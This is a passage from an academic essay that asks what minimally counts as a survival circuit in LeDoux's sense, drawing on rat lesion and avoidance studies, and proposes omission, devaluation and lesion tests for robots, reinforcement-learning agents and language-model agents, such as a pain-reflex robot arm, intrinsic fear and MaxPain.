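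But the table classifies what a stimulus does, and one stimulus can act on several circuits. In the accompanying diagram, the survival circuit connects to separate systems for motivation and reinforcement, and LeDoux notes that the stimulus might also influence those systems by other routes. A tone could therefore motivate a rat without acting through the survival circuit.

Some evidence suggests that survival circuits contribute to motivation. In experiments that LeDoux cites, a hungry rat presses a bar for food more when it gets a signal for food, slightly more when it gets a signal for water, and less when it gets a signal for shock. If motivation were just a general boost, any important signal should increase pressing. The effect instead depends on which need or danger the signal concerns, which is the information a survival circuit provides. LeDoux suggests that reinforcement also combines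 general and specific processes. A general system, probably involving dopamine, strengthens the response, while the survival circuit helps give the stimulus the value that engages this system.

The amygdala evidence is mixed. Damage to the central nucleus reduces freezing and also stops a threatening tone from increasing avoidance, so reactions and motivation share at least one component in rats. Kim and colleagues also played rats a tone that had preceded shock, then measured c-Fos, a marker of recent cell activity. Levels did not differ between rats with and without avoidance training, and both groups had higher levels than rats with no training at all. We would expect this if the same evaluation of the tone can lead to freezing or increase avoidance, though similar levels do not show that the same cells were active.

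However, *Medial Amygdala Lesions Selectively Block Aversive Pavlovian–Instrumental Transfer in Rats* reports that damage to a different nucleus removes only the tone's effect on learned responding. If so, a rat can have a mechanism that evaluates threats and organises reactions but no longer invigorates learned action. It would be odd to say that such a rat had lost its defence circuit.

On this view, none of the four mechanisms qualifies alone. The one for freezing does not influence learned action, and the one for early avoidance does not produce an inborn reaction. An intact rat has both mechanisms, so mammals at least can meet the requirement. But LeDoux attributes survival circuits to all complex animals, including invertebrates. His invertebrate examples include innate behaviour in flies and worms and defensive conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, and he does not first ask whether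 a threat can reinforce new actions in these animals. Driving learned action is therefore more plausibly a common effect of survival circuits than a condition for having one.

### Must the animal learn to avoid?

Someone might also argue that a survival circuit must produce learned avoidance, because it should protect the animal and only crossing does that in the shuttle box. A rat that freezes stays on the electrified floor and gets a shock on every trial.

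Rats that only freeze are the main problem for this argument. *Heterogeneity in signaled active avoidance learning* sorts rats into Rapid Avoiders, Slow Avoiders and Non-Avoiders, and suggests that the last two groups may be less able to suppress their defensive reactions. Damage to the central nucleus reduces their freezing and restores avoidance. If a survival circuit required learned avoidance, this damage could give a Non-Avoider a survival circuit by destroying part of the brain that organises its response to threats. Since a mechanism can have a protective function without always succeeding, a better explanation is that the rat already had a survival circuit, but its reaction was badly suited to the box.

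Learned avoidance is not sufficient either. An overtrained rat that crosses purely out of habit does so when it hears the tone, regardless of what crossing now achieves. Its mechanism detects the tone but need not evaluate it as a threat. The habit may protect the rat extremely well, but it lacks the threat evaluation that distinguishes a survival circuit from a reflex.

However, avoidance that no longer depends on part of the amygdala may still involve threat evaluation. When *Lateral and Basal Amygdala Account for Opposite Behavioral Responses* tested month-old memories, rats with damage to the lateral nucleus still kept away from the tone that had preceded shock. The 13 rats with damage to the basal nucleus did not, and they split their time between being near the tone and far from it about as untrained rats did. The rats with lateral damage evidently still treated the tone as a threat,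 although the association with shock first forms in the lateral nucleus.

Brain activity in persistent avoiders is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Among the rats trained for eight days in *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, those that kept avoiding after extinction had more activity in the prelimbic cortex and nucleus accumbens than those that stopped. Their basolateral amygdala, which includes the lateral and basal nuclei, was not more active. But the comparison did not include untrained rats, so the amygdala may have been active in both groups.

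If learned avoidance were required, both kinds of avoidance would therefore qualify, including a habit that may not involve evaluating a threat. This requirement would exclude freezing, which is LeDoux's standard example of what a defence circuit controls.

### Readiness without a fixed response

Scarantino's idea of prioritised tendencies implies a different minimum requirement for a survival circuit. The circuit must make dealing with a threat urgent, but no particular response has to be built in. By this standard, the imaginary animal that learns its defences from its parents would have a survival circuit, as long as threats made it use those defences before doing anything else.

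On this view, freezing counts only if the threat could also have led to another response. The mice that froze when their shelter was closed and ran when it was open plausibly meet this condition. Early avoidance counts if the rat gives it priority and would try another way out if it could not cross. Startle does not count, although Scarantino makes an exception for emergencies. A pure habit does not count either, because the tone triggers one learned movement that is not part of a wider tendency.

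LeDoux could object that freezing starts too early to depend on a state of readiness. He attributes it to a local state within the circuit because the body-wide state develops too slowly to explain it. Scarantino could accept this timing and say that the local state is the readiness. They would then disagree about whether the local state commits the animal to one reaction or favours a range of them. Experimenters could investigate this by opening or closing an exit just after a threat appears.

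In Fanselow's view, intense fear leaves only evolved responses available. If a survival circuit had to be flexible at every moment, it would then stop counting as one when the danger was greatest. It makes more sense to require that the same circuit be able to produce different responses on different occasions, even if an extreme threat leaves only one.

Scarantino may not want a strict requirement. Following the philosopher Richard Boyd, Scarantino treats basic emotions as *homeostatic property clusters*, kinds whose members tend to share certain properties because underlying causes keep those properties together, although no single property is essential. Biological species are an example, since a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. If survival circuits are also such a kind, then evaluation, priority, inborn reactions and an influence on learning usually go together, and a mechanism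 with most of them is a clear case. This suits the rat, in which the central nucleus contributes to several of these properties. It is less helpful for a mechanism that has only one or two of them, because the idea of a cluster doesn't specify how many are enough.

### Are these separate mechanisms at all?

All of these proposals assume that reflexes, reactions and learned actions come from mechanisms we can tell apart. Barrett and Finlay doubt this because of *degeneracy*, the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. If different circuits can produce freezing, there may be no single freezing circuit to include in a survival circuit or exclude from it.

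Barrett and Finlay do not reject survival circuits altogether, and they call their proposals "friendly amendments". In *Survival circuits*, Barrett accepts that people have such circuits for fighting, fleeing, feeding and mating, and denies only that these circuits are dedicated to emotion or match emotion concepts one-to-one. LeDoux could agree with that and still think that freezing and avoidance have separate mechanisms.

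LeDoux's 2012 reply to Barrett concerns an older argument, based on scans that show similar brain areas active in different emotions. LeDoux answers that scans are too coarse to show whether the mechanisms are the same. For example, recordings from primates have found that different cells in the lateral and basal amygdala process good and bad signals. This is a fair answer about scans, but it does not address degeneracy, the view that there can be many sets of cells and that no one of them is essential.

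The lesion results are a better reply. Damage to the central nucleus impairs freezing but not avoidance, while silencing the shell of the nucleus accumbens impairs avoidance but not freezing. Damage in one place should rarely have such selective effects if each response had many interchangeable mechanisms. The rat may have other ways to produce each response, but they do not fully compensate in these experiments.

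Studies of individual cell types partly support both LeDoux and Barrett and Finlay. Neuroscience News' *How the Amygdala Decides Between Freezing and Fleeing* describes work at Tulane University on two types of neuron, named after the chemicals CRF and somatostatin. The CRF neurons drive intense escape responses such as jumping, while the somatostatin neurons promote less intense ones, such as freezing or darting. Different cells contribute to different defences, as LeDoux would expect. But the somatostatin neurons promote both freezing and darting, which are opposite kinds of movement, so the divisions between mechanisms may follow the intensity of the response more closely than they follow our categories of behaviour.

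Survival circuits are less vulnerable to this objection if they are defined by function. Barrett and Finlay themselves describe a hierarchy in which a general concept, such as protecting oneself from a predator, includes intentions to run, attack or freeze. A mechanism that detects the threat and gives protection priority could be a survival circuit whichever neurons complete the movement, even if its wiring and output vary.

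The most defensible minimum is therefore a mechanism that evaluates threats and prioritizes a protective response it controls. An inborn reaction such as freezing can be that response, and LeDoux's wording often implies that only an inborn reaction can. His functional definition does not require this, so a learned response could also qualify, provided that the mechanism still evaluates the threat. The table shows, for each of the five stricter or looser answers, whether a mechanism that produced only one of the four responses would qualify.

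| What a survival circuit needs | Startle | Freezing | Early avoidance | Overtrained avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reflex is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threat evaluation and an inborn reaction | No | Yes | No, because the response is learned | No |
| An inborn reaction and an influence on learned action | No | Not by itself | Not by itself | No |
| Learned avoidance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
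| Prioritised readiness, with no fixed response | No | Only if the threat can also lead to other responses | Yes, if other acts can replace crossing | No, if it is purely a habit |

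## How to test an artificial component

Some experiments can be run on a program but not on a rat. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that an exact copy of a trained machine can serve as its control, because the two differ only in the experience the tester gives one of them. The tester can also stop all learning during a test, read the program's internal values and switch off one part at a time. But designers can give a machine almost any combination of properties, so a result that identifies a reflex in a rat may be weaker evidence of one in a robot.

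### Four carts and a barrier

Four hypothetical carts with the same body but different programs carry parcels along a track. Now and then a buzzer sounds for five seconds, and then a barrier swings across the track just ahead of a cart. The barrier hits the cart unless it has stopped or backed away. All four carts usually avoid the barrier.

- The *fixed stop* brakes while the buzzer sounds, and brakes harder when the buzzer is louder. It learns nothing.
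- The *detector* predicts whether something is about to rush at the cart. When the prediction passes a threshold, the cart backs up one metre. A proximity sensor triggers this routine from the start, and the buzzer has become a trigger by preceding the barrier.
- The *actor-critic* has learned by trial and error to back away, and its actor stores that preference.
- The *planner* has learned what leads to what. Each time it chooses, it compares the harm of a hit, −1, with the cost of a delay, −0.1.

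The detector is an example of Pavlovian control, which Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues describe in *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) as a fixed response to either a stimulus or a learned prediction of it. The robot arm in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (2023) also works this way, backing off by a preset amount.

### The procedure

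Each test should start from a fresh copy of the trained cart, so that one test does not affect the next.

1. **Name the component and the harm.** The component could be the detector, the critic or the whole program. The harm could be the hit, the delay it causes or a lower score.
2. **Vary the trigger's intensity.** Play the buzzer at several volumes but leave the barrier unchanged. Measure the size of the response only on trials where it occurs.
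3. **Pair a new cue with the harm.** Lock the wheels, so that the cart cannot learn from its own movements, and light a lamp before the barrier swings. Then unlock the wheels and show the lamp alone. A control copy gets the lamp and the barrier at unrelated times.
4. **Run an omission test.** Leave learning on, and make the barrier hit the cart only if it stops or backs away.
5. **Devalue the outcome.** Pad the barrier and let the cart discover, without the buzzer, that hits are now harmless. Then switch learning off and sound the buzzer.
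6. **Interrupt the response.** Hold the cart still for a second and silence the buzzer, with the barrier still due. Release the cart and see whether it goes back to avoiding the barrier.
7. **Disable the component.** See which responses survive, and check that the cart can still deliver parcels, since general damage could also abolish avoidance.

| Test | Fixed stop | Detector | Actor-critic | Planner |
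|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louder buzzer | Brakes harder, because force follows volume | Makes the same retreat whenever the prediction passes the threshold | Makes the same retreat, perhaps less often at unfamiliar volumes | Does not change, because volume does not alter the expected harm |
| New cue | Ignores the lamp, because it cannot learn | Retreats at once, because the lamp now predicts the barrier | Has no preference yet, because it has never acted with the lamp on | Avoids at once, by combining the lamp's meaning with what it knows about stopping |
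| Omission | Keeps braking | Keeps retreating, because the barrier follows each retreat and confirms the prediction | Gives up retreating, perhaps slowly | Gives up once its model includes the new consequence |
| Devaluation | Keeps braking | Keeps retreating, because it predicts the barrier and not the damage | Keeps retreating, because its stored preference is unchanged | Drives on, because a delay now costs more than a hit |
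| Interruption | Drives on, because the buzzer is silent | Drives on, because the cue has gone | Drives on, because its input no longer includes the buzzer | Avoids again, because it still expects the barrier |
| Disabling | Stops braking without its rule | Stops retreating without its predictor and sensor, but the tester can still start the routine directly | Keeps retreating without its critic, but not without its actor | Drives into the barrier without its estimate of harm, but still delivers parcels |

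The new cue and the omission test are enough to tell these four carts apart. Intensity is less informative than in animals, because a designer could just as easily make the brake all-or-none. Persistence after an interruption is also easy to build in. An emergency stop that stays on until someone resets it persists without any state of readiness, so the tester should jam the usual response and check whether the cart produces another.

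A detector could pass the devaluation test if its designer made the retreat depend on how harmful a hit currently is. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that Pavlovian responses in people adapt quickly when an outcome's value changes. Passing the devaluation test is therefore good evidence of goal-directed control only after the omission test has shown that its consequences control the response.

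Disabling a component works best one stage at a time. *The neural circuits of innate fear* (Silva, Gross and Gräff, 2016) divides the circuits for innate fear in rodents into units for detection, integration and output. Removing any of the corresponding parts of the detector cart would stop it from retreating. To find out which part evaluates the threat, the tester has to remove each one separately and see what the others can still do.

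### How long an omission test takes

A heavily trained actor-critic can be mistaken for a detector if the omission test is too short. Suppose its preference for retreating exceeds its preference for driving on by 4, and both learning rates are 0.5. The buzzer's value starts at −0.1, the penalty for the delay. A punished retreat yields −1.1, so the first error is −1. The error then halves with each punished retreat, for a total of −2, which reduces the lead of 4 by only 1. By then the critic's prediction matches the outcome, so further hits don't change the actor.

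When retreating has a lead of 3, the cart drives on in only about one trial in 21 under the standard choice rule. When it does, it learns that driving on is safe. This, together with later retreats that turn out worse than expected, reduces the lead by 1.1. Three such trials reverse the preference, but the cart needs roughly 30 trials in total to get there. A tester who stopped after ten would probably mistake a learned response for a built-in one.

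The test is quicker with a copy that has had no avoidance training. The tester first pairs the buzzer with the barrier while the wheels are locked, then unlocks them and punishes every retreat. The detector will retreat anyway. The actor-critic has no learned preference for retreating, so it soon learns to keep driving.

Machines also allow a version of the yoked control. In *From Prediction to Self* (2026), control agents act on random noise that matches the real agents' actions in average, spread and rhythm. The noise preserves the pattern of movement, but an agent's internal state no longer determines what it does.

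Some agents combine built-in and learned control. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, simulated an omission test in which an agent earned a reward only by not pecking. Its program treated pecking as the innate response to an expected reward. The probability of withholding the peck was

p = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q_N − q_G) − ωv])

where q_N and q_G are the learned values of withholding and pecking, v is the expected reward, and ω is the weight of the innate response. The number μ sets how strongly the agent favours the better option, and σ converts the result into a probability.

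With ω at 0.2, the agent eventually withheld almost every time. With ω at 0.8, it withheld only about 40% of the time, although it had learned that pecking earned nothing. At ω = 2/3, it withheld half the time, whatever the value of μ. Once learning is complete, q_N is 1, q_G is 0 and v equals p, so at p = 1/2 the bracketed term is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, and σ(0) = 1/2. Partial withholding can therefore come from mixed control as well as from unfinished learning. The tester can distinguish these by setting ω to 0 and repeating the test.

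Habits may also make the result of an omission test ambiguous. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reports that some recent accounts attribute habits to repetition rather than equating them with model-free learning. A program that strengthened whatever it did often might keep retreating throughout the test, even if it had originally learned to retreat because of the consequences.

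### Devaluation tests for trained agents

Researchers already have a devaluation test for learning agents, although it uses rewards instead of harm. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) place two goals at opposite ends of an environment, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The agent learns to head for the better goal. The experimenters reduce that goal's value to 1 and let the agent experience the change only from close by, where it cannot leave without ending the episode. They then start the agent about halfway between the goals.

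An agent that plans should now head for the goal worth 2, even though it has not visited that goal since the change. In a simple grid, a planner that recalculated all its values switched immediately. Q-learning, a model-free method, needed more training, and its failures along the way amounted to about 39,500 lost training steps. An experimenter could adapt the test to defence by making one of two hazards harmless and checking whether the agent changes its route while still at a distance from that hazard.

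Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues improved the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) and froze the agent's weights, internal models and store of past experience during each evaluation. Two model-based agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly, as a third, MuZero, had in the earlier study. So an agent can plan with a model and still adapt poorly.

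Wan and colleagues traced some failures to specific design choices. One simple planner updated values only for the place it was currently in, so the change never affected its values for other places. Another predicted two steps ahead assuming it would keep acting as before. After the change, both planners mostly moved back and forth and got less reward than a model-free agent, which kept going to the devalued goal and received 1. A tester who looked only at the scores would have thought the model-free agent was the most adaptable of the three.

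Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment, which nobody has yet run, for an agent based on a language model. One copy of the agent trains briefly on which responses to cues earn rewards, and an identical copy trains on the same task for longer. The experimenter devalues an outcome, tests both copies without feedback, and asks them what each response used to earn. The experimenter then silences the internal pathway from cue to response.

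| | Habit too strong | Goal-directed control too weak |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent ignores devaluation | Only after long training | After short or long training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Intact | Impaired |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | Restores sensitivity to the outcome | Does not restore it |

The devaluation experiments on people with OCD could not distinguish between these explanations. Silencing a machine's habitual and goal-directed parts one at a time could, but only if the parts are distinct enough to silence separately.

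In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test. They kept an agent's situation fixed but replaced its task with one for which its recorded next action was wrong. For example, if the recorded action was to choose blue on a shopping page, the new task asked for red. In most settings, models repeated the wrong action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

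This result looks like the effect of overtraining in rats, and it shows that an agent can have the right information without acting on it. But the experimenters changed the instruction, not the value of an outcome the agent had experienced, so the result is stronger evidence that context can take over control of an action than it is of a habit in the strict sense.

### Scores for goal-directedness

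Other methods measure how fully an agent pursues a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

Everitt and colleagues estimate an agent's abilities from separate subtasks. Suppose random choices would build a tower 14 centimetres high, the agent's measuring skills would allow 18, and it builds one of 17. It scores 3/4 because it added 3 of the 4 centimetres its skills allowed beyond random choice. A clumsy agent that does its best can therefore score 1. They also knock down a half-built tower to see whether the agent starts again, which resembles the interruption test.

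A well-trained habit can also score 1. The actor-critic cart avoids the barrier as reliably as the planner does, and their behaviour differs only after someone pads the barrier. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with counting how many measurements an agent takes, because a language model can get stuck repeating itself. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that has the same problem. The protocol puts purely reactive behaviour at the bottom of its scale and checks whether a goal stays stable when someone tries to redirect the agent, but a strong habit is also hard to redirect.

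In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with measurements inside the model. Their agent moved through a grid and always collected a key when it needed one to open a door. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key on 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They also decoded plans several steps long from the model's internal activity. This shows that the information is present, but it would be stronger evidence that the agent uses the information if disabling it changed the agent's behaviour.

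Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal can always be specified more finely. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The padded barrier raises the same problem. If a harmless hit still carries a delay penalty of 0.2, the planner will keep stopping, because the penalty for stopping is only 0.1, and the tester may wrongly call this a habit. Removing the delay as well would show whether it is one. Their objection is strong against a single score for goal-directedness, but weaker against a test of whether one response depends on one named outcome.

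### Which carts have a survival circuit?

The tests show how each cart works. Whether its mechanism counts as a survival circuit also depends on which layers one requires.

| What a survival circuit needs | Fixed stop | Detector | Actor-critic | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reflex is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threat evaluation and an inborn reaction | No | Yes, if a built-in response counts as inborn | No | No |
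| An inborn reaction and an influence on learned action | No | No, because the cart learns no actions | No | No |
| Learned avoidance | No | No | Yes | Yes, because it learned its model from experience |
| Prioritised readiness, with no fixed response | No | No, because it has only one response | No, because it repeats a stored response | Yes, if danger interrupts its other work |

The choice of requirement, an inborn reaction or learned avoidance, determines whether the detector or the actor-critic passes. If the two programs were connected so that the detector's prediction also helped to train the actor, the cart would meet the third requirement in the table.

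Under the minimum requirement defended earlier, a mechanism must evaluate threats and prioritise a protective response it controls. The detector qualifies because its prediction of danger overrides the delivery. The planner qualifies if the prospect of a hit can interrupt what it is doing, but the component then includes both its estimate of harm and the planning that depends on that estimate. The trained actor-critic is the hardest case because its critic evaluates the buzzer, yet disabling the critic leaves the retreat intact, so the trained response no longer depends on that evaluation.

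### Must the damage be real?

A tester also has to decide what counts as harm. On a strict view, harm must threaten the system's own continued operation. That fits the word "survival", but most simulated agents face no such threat. In the rat model of *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning*, a shock counts as −4 or −8 and a lever press as −0.2, but no shock makes the simulated rat less able to press the lever.

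The agent in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) has a health level that its encounters can reduce, and it scores each action by how long it can expect to remain viable afterwards. Harm therefore affects what the agent can do later, at least within the simulation. But the computer running it is in no danger, so the agent will not satisfy someone who requires a real threat to the machine.

The strict view is awkward because a perfect simulation of a rat's defence circuit would not count as a survival circuit, although the same program would count if it controlled a robot that could break. Under the lenient view, any penalty counts, so an agent that avoids losing points in a card game might have a survival circuit. A reasonable compromise is to require that the harm reduce the agent's ability to keep acting in its own environment. A tester who accepts any penalty can still learn how a mechanism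 is organised, but has less reason to call it a survival circuit.

### Can a designer supply the innate part?

In *Surviving threats*, LeDoux and Daw define innate behaviours as those that all members of a species share as part of their heritage and that require very little learning. A retreat response installed in every cart at the factory fits this definition fairly well, although it comes from a designer instead of ancestors. If the point of calling a response innate is that the individual did not have to learn it, a response can be innate even if a designer supplied it instead of evolution.

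Training is harder to classify. Suppose a company trains one actor-critic, freezes its preferences and copies them into a thousand carts. The program learned to retreat from consequences during training, but none of the carts did any learning. The retreat is inborn if training corresponds to evolution, but a habit if training is part of the individual's life, so the tester should specify when that life begins. This choice matters most to those who require an inborn reaction. The choice alone cannot make the frozen actor-critic a survival circuit, because the retreat still does not depend on evaluating a threat.

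### Names, penalties and retraining

A module's name is not evidence of what it does. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a memory module that adds a "fear" signal to an agent's reward and discourages it from entering certain states that end an episode ("death" in the title). The module may work well, but it would behave identically if its designers had called the signal a penalty. To avoid being misled by names, the tester can give every part a neutral name and have someone else run the tests.

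A negative reward is also easy to mistake for a threat detector. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward as feedback from the environment, which includes everything outside the agent. The −1 therefore comes from outside the cart, and only after a hit, whereas a threat detector must be inside the cart and respond to signs of harm before it happens.

The critic's value for the buzzer is a better candidate, but a low value may also mean that the cart predicts a lost parcel. The tester could train the cart with one cue for a hit and another for a lost parcel that carries the same penalty. A threat detector should respond differently to the two cues, but a critic that stores only a total value will not.

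Learning during a devaluation test can make a habit look goal-directed, in both machines and rats. Switching learning off too early can make a planner look like a habit, because a planner that never had the chance to learn about the padding will keep avoiding the barrier. Learning therefore has to be on while the outcome changes and off when the buzzer returns.

A language model can adapt to the text of the current conversation even when its weights are frozen. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes that depend on this text from changes in the weights, which persist in a new conversation. Besides freezing the weights, testers should therefore start each trial from an identical conversation that contains no earlier trials.

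Language models are also trained on text about avoidance, habits and fear, so they may produce the expected result by reproducing patterns from that text. To test this, Schulz and Scheuber suggest describing the training to a copy of the model that has not undergone it. If the copy then behaves like the trained model, the result does not show that training did more than a description could. They examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies on models trained on text had used such a test to rule out this explanation.

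## Robots, learning agents and language models under the tests

Engineers usually measure whether a machine avoids harm, and seldom ask which process makes it do so. Their papers report collisions, falls and scores, but rarely an omission or devaluation test. A reader can often predict the result of a missing test from the published algorithm. These predictions can be wrong, because trained systems do not always behave as their design suggests, as the poor adaptation of PlaNet and DreamerV2 showed.

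### A robot arm that withdraws from contact

*An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* (Kuehn and Haddadin, 2016) describes a controller that makes a robot arm pull back from contacts that might damage it. The controller uses signals from a simulated skin two centimetres thick, with three layers of artificial receptors. An object that presses deeper stimulates more receptors, and each one fires, pauses and fires again while the contact lasts. The controller combines these signals to measure the pressure, depth, speed and repetition of contacts, and sorts contacts into four classes by the pressure signal.

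| Class | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| No pain | Holds its position and compensates for the disturbance |
| Light pain | Retreats smoothly, then returns when the contact ends |
| Moderate pain | Retreats faster and further, then returns more slowly |
| Severe pain | Abandons the task and goes limp, supporting only its own weight |

Kuehn and Haddadin use "pain" to mean only this classification of signals. They set aside the emotional experience, much as LeDoux separates defence from felt fear.

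They tried the controller on a seven-jointed KUKA arm with a touch sensor at its tip, whose readings replaced those of the simulated skin. When a person pressed the sensor with a finger, the arm retreated further from a moderate press than from a light one. After a severe press, it went limp and needed human help to resume its task. The arm also withdrew from a cup of freshly boiled water. Once the temperature signal crossed a threshold, every joint moved by five degrees, and the arm waited four seconds before returning.

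The retreat from pressure is a reflex by the criterion of intensity. Within each class, the arm's target position moves away at a speed proportional to the pressure, and the speed per unit of pressure is 1.5 times as high in the moderate class as in the light one. But going limp is a different response, not a stronger retreat, and the retreat from heat is the same size however far the signal exceeds its threshold. A single arm can therefore have both graded and all-or-none responses simply because its designers chose them.

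Kuehn and Haddadin did not test whether the arm could learn a new trigger, and the controller they describe has no means of doing so. A lamp that came on before every blow would have no effect on the arm. An omission test would not change its retreat either, because the designers set the strength of each response by hand and consequences do not alter that strength. Repeated contacts do make the arm stiffer for a while, but this requires no pairing of one stimulus with another. The effect is similar to the increased startle in the rats after several minutes of bright light.

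It is harder to decide whether the arm evaluates threats. Pressure is a fairly direct measure of what could break a robot, whereas a loud noise is weak evidence of danger to a rat. The controller also prioritises retreat over the task. On a generous reading, it therefore meets the minimum requirement for a survival circuit, with a built-in response. But it cannot recognise a danger before contact, and it responds the same way to a finger and a falling beam if they press equally hard. That makes it more like the cart that brakes when a buzzer sounds than the one that predicts a barrier.

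### A learned danger predictor

An agent that has learned to avoid a danger can later forget it. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. A DQN trains on a store of its past experience. Once the agent reliably avoids a catastrophe, its new experience contains no examples of one, and the old examples drop out of the store or become a tiny part of it. As training continues, the network gradually forgets what it learned about the danger, and the agent runs into it again.

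Solomon's dogs did not forget in this way, and neither did the simple actor-critic, which stored each preference separately. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so learning about one situation can change what the agent does in another.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the forgetting in a game called Adventure Seeker. The player's position on a hill runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top edge. Each turn, the player moves up or down by 0.01, plus a random error, and receives a reward equal to its new height. If it passes the edge, it falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to move up when below a certain point and down when above it. A DQN soon learns a good policy, but with more training it starts climbing everywhere and falls off the edge.

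*Intrinsic fear* adds a second network, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few moves. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states in a danger store and the earlier ones in a safe store. It draws half of each training batch from each store, so that the second network keeps seeing dangerous states however rare they become. The prediction then lowers the value that the DQN learns:

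y = r + max Q(next) − λF(next)

Here r is the reward, max Q(next) is the value of the best action in the next state, F(next) is the predicted probability of catastrophe, and λ is the weight on that probability. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, so a predicted 50% chance of catastrophe lowered the target by 20, although the reward for a turn was at most 1.

All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept falling. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, an ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, but the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. Intrinsic fear also reduced deaths in Asteroids. In Seaquest, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have taken more risks to score more points.

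"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" argues that a large negative reward would not stop an agent from repeating catastrophes, because the penalties are lost when the catastrophes drop out of its replay memory. The experiments do not directly compare intrinsic fear with a deep Q-network (DQN) that received a larger penalty. They do include a DQN that replayed catastrophes more often, and it did no better than an ordinary DQN. This suggests that the agent needs to learn which states lead to harm, as well as remember the harm itself.

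The warning must also come early enough. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents failed when the second network learned to predict catastrophes only five moves ahead, because by then the agent could no longer stop the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues extended the warning period to 20 moves. In the more successful runs, the network often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could learn from mild danger as well as certain disaster.

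Intrinsic fear can reduce an agent's reward, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, an agent that learns perfectly under intrinsic fear loses at most λε in average reward. If λ is 0.5 and ε is 1%, the limit is 0.005. If λ is 40 and ε is 2.5%, the limit is 1, which is all the available reward, so the proof no longer guarantees anything.

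The danger predictor evaluates threats, but it does not control a protective response. The agent chooses actions from the DQN's values alone, so disabling the predictor after training should make no immediate difference. If learning continued without it, the avoidance might fade. Much like fear in Mowrer's theory, the predictor trains the response, except that here the response can occur without it. The predictor therefore does not meet the minimum requirement for a survival circuit.

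A devaluation test would probably show that the avoidance is habitual. If someone put a net under the hill so that falling was harmless, the agent's values would still steer it away from the edge, and it would have little chance to discover the net. Even if it returned, the predictor would change slowly. If a position made up 2% of the danger store and had come to make up 2% of the safe store, its predicted danger would still be 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.5, and the penalty there would still be 20.

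The memory module in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* retrieves earlier encounters to estimate how frightening the present one is, a design based partly on the amygdala and hippocampus. The penalty also comes from inside the agent, but if it only trains a response, it has the same limitation as Lipton's predictor.

### Learning the worst case separately

An ordinary learning agent adds rewards and punishments together. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) trace this kind of algorithm to research on how animals seek reward, and note that scientists know much less about learning from punishment. In *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, Elfwing and Seymour introduced MaxPain, an agent that learns about reward and punishment separately. One part learns the best that could follow from each action, the other learns the worst, and the agent combines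 both when it chooses an action.

The difference matters whenever the agent can avoid a harm. Suppose a corridor leads to a junction with a pit on one side, worth −1, and a safe exit on the other, worth 0. An ordinary Q-learner values the junction at 0, the value of its best option, so it assigns no negative value to the corridor. MaxPain's punishment learner uses the worst option and values the junction at −1. If each step back brings the value a tenth closer to 0, the last square of the corridor is worth −0.9 and the one before it −0.81. If another route leads to the same reward, the agent then has a reason to take that route while it is still far from the pit.

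This caution helps an agent that still explores at random or makes mistakes. Early in learning, MaxPain behaved much more safely than standard methods, both in a grid of squares and in a version of mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. But an agent that never makes mistakes may avoid a corridor it could safely use.

Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, tested compromises between the best case and the worst. Their method combines the values Q of the available actions as

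(1/η) log[average of exp(ηQ)]

A large positive η gives the best value, a large negative η gives the worst, and an η near 0 gives the average. For the pit and the exit, η = 2 gives −0.28 and η = −2 gives −0.72. In two simple environments, punishments were effective at changing the values of earlier states only when η was negative.

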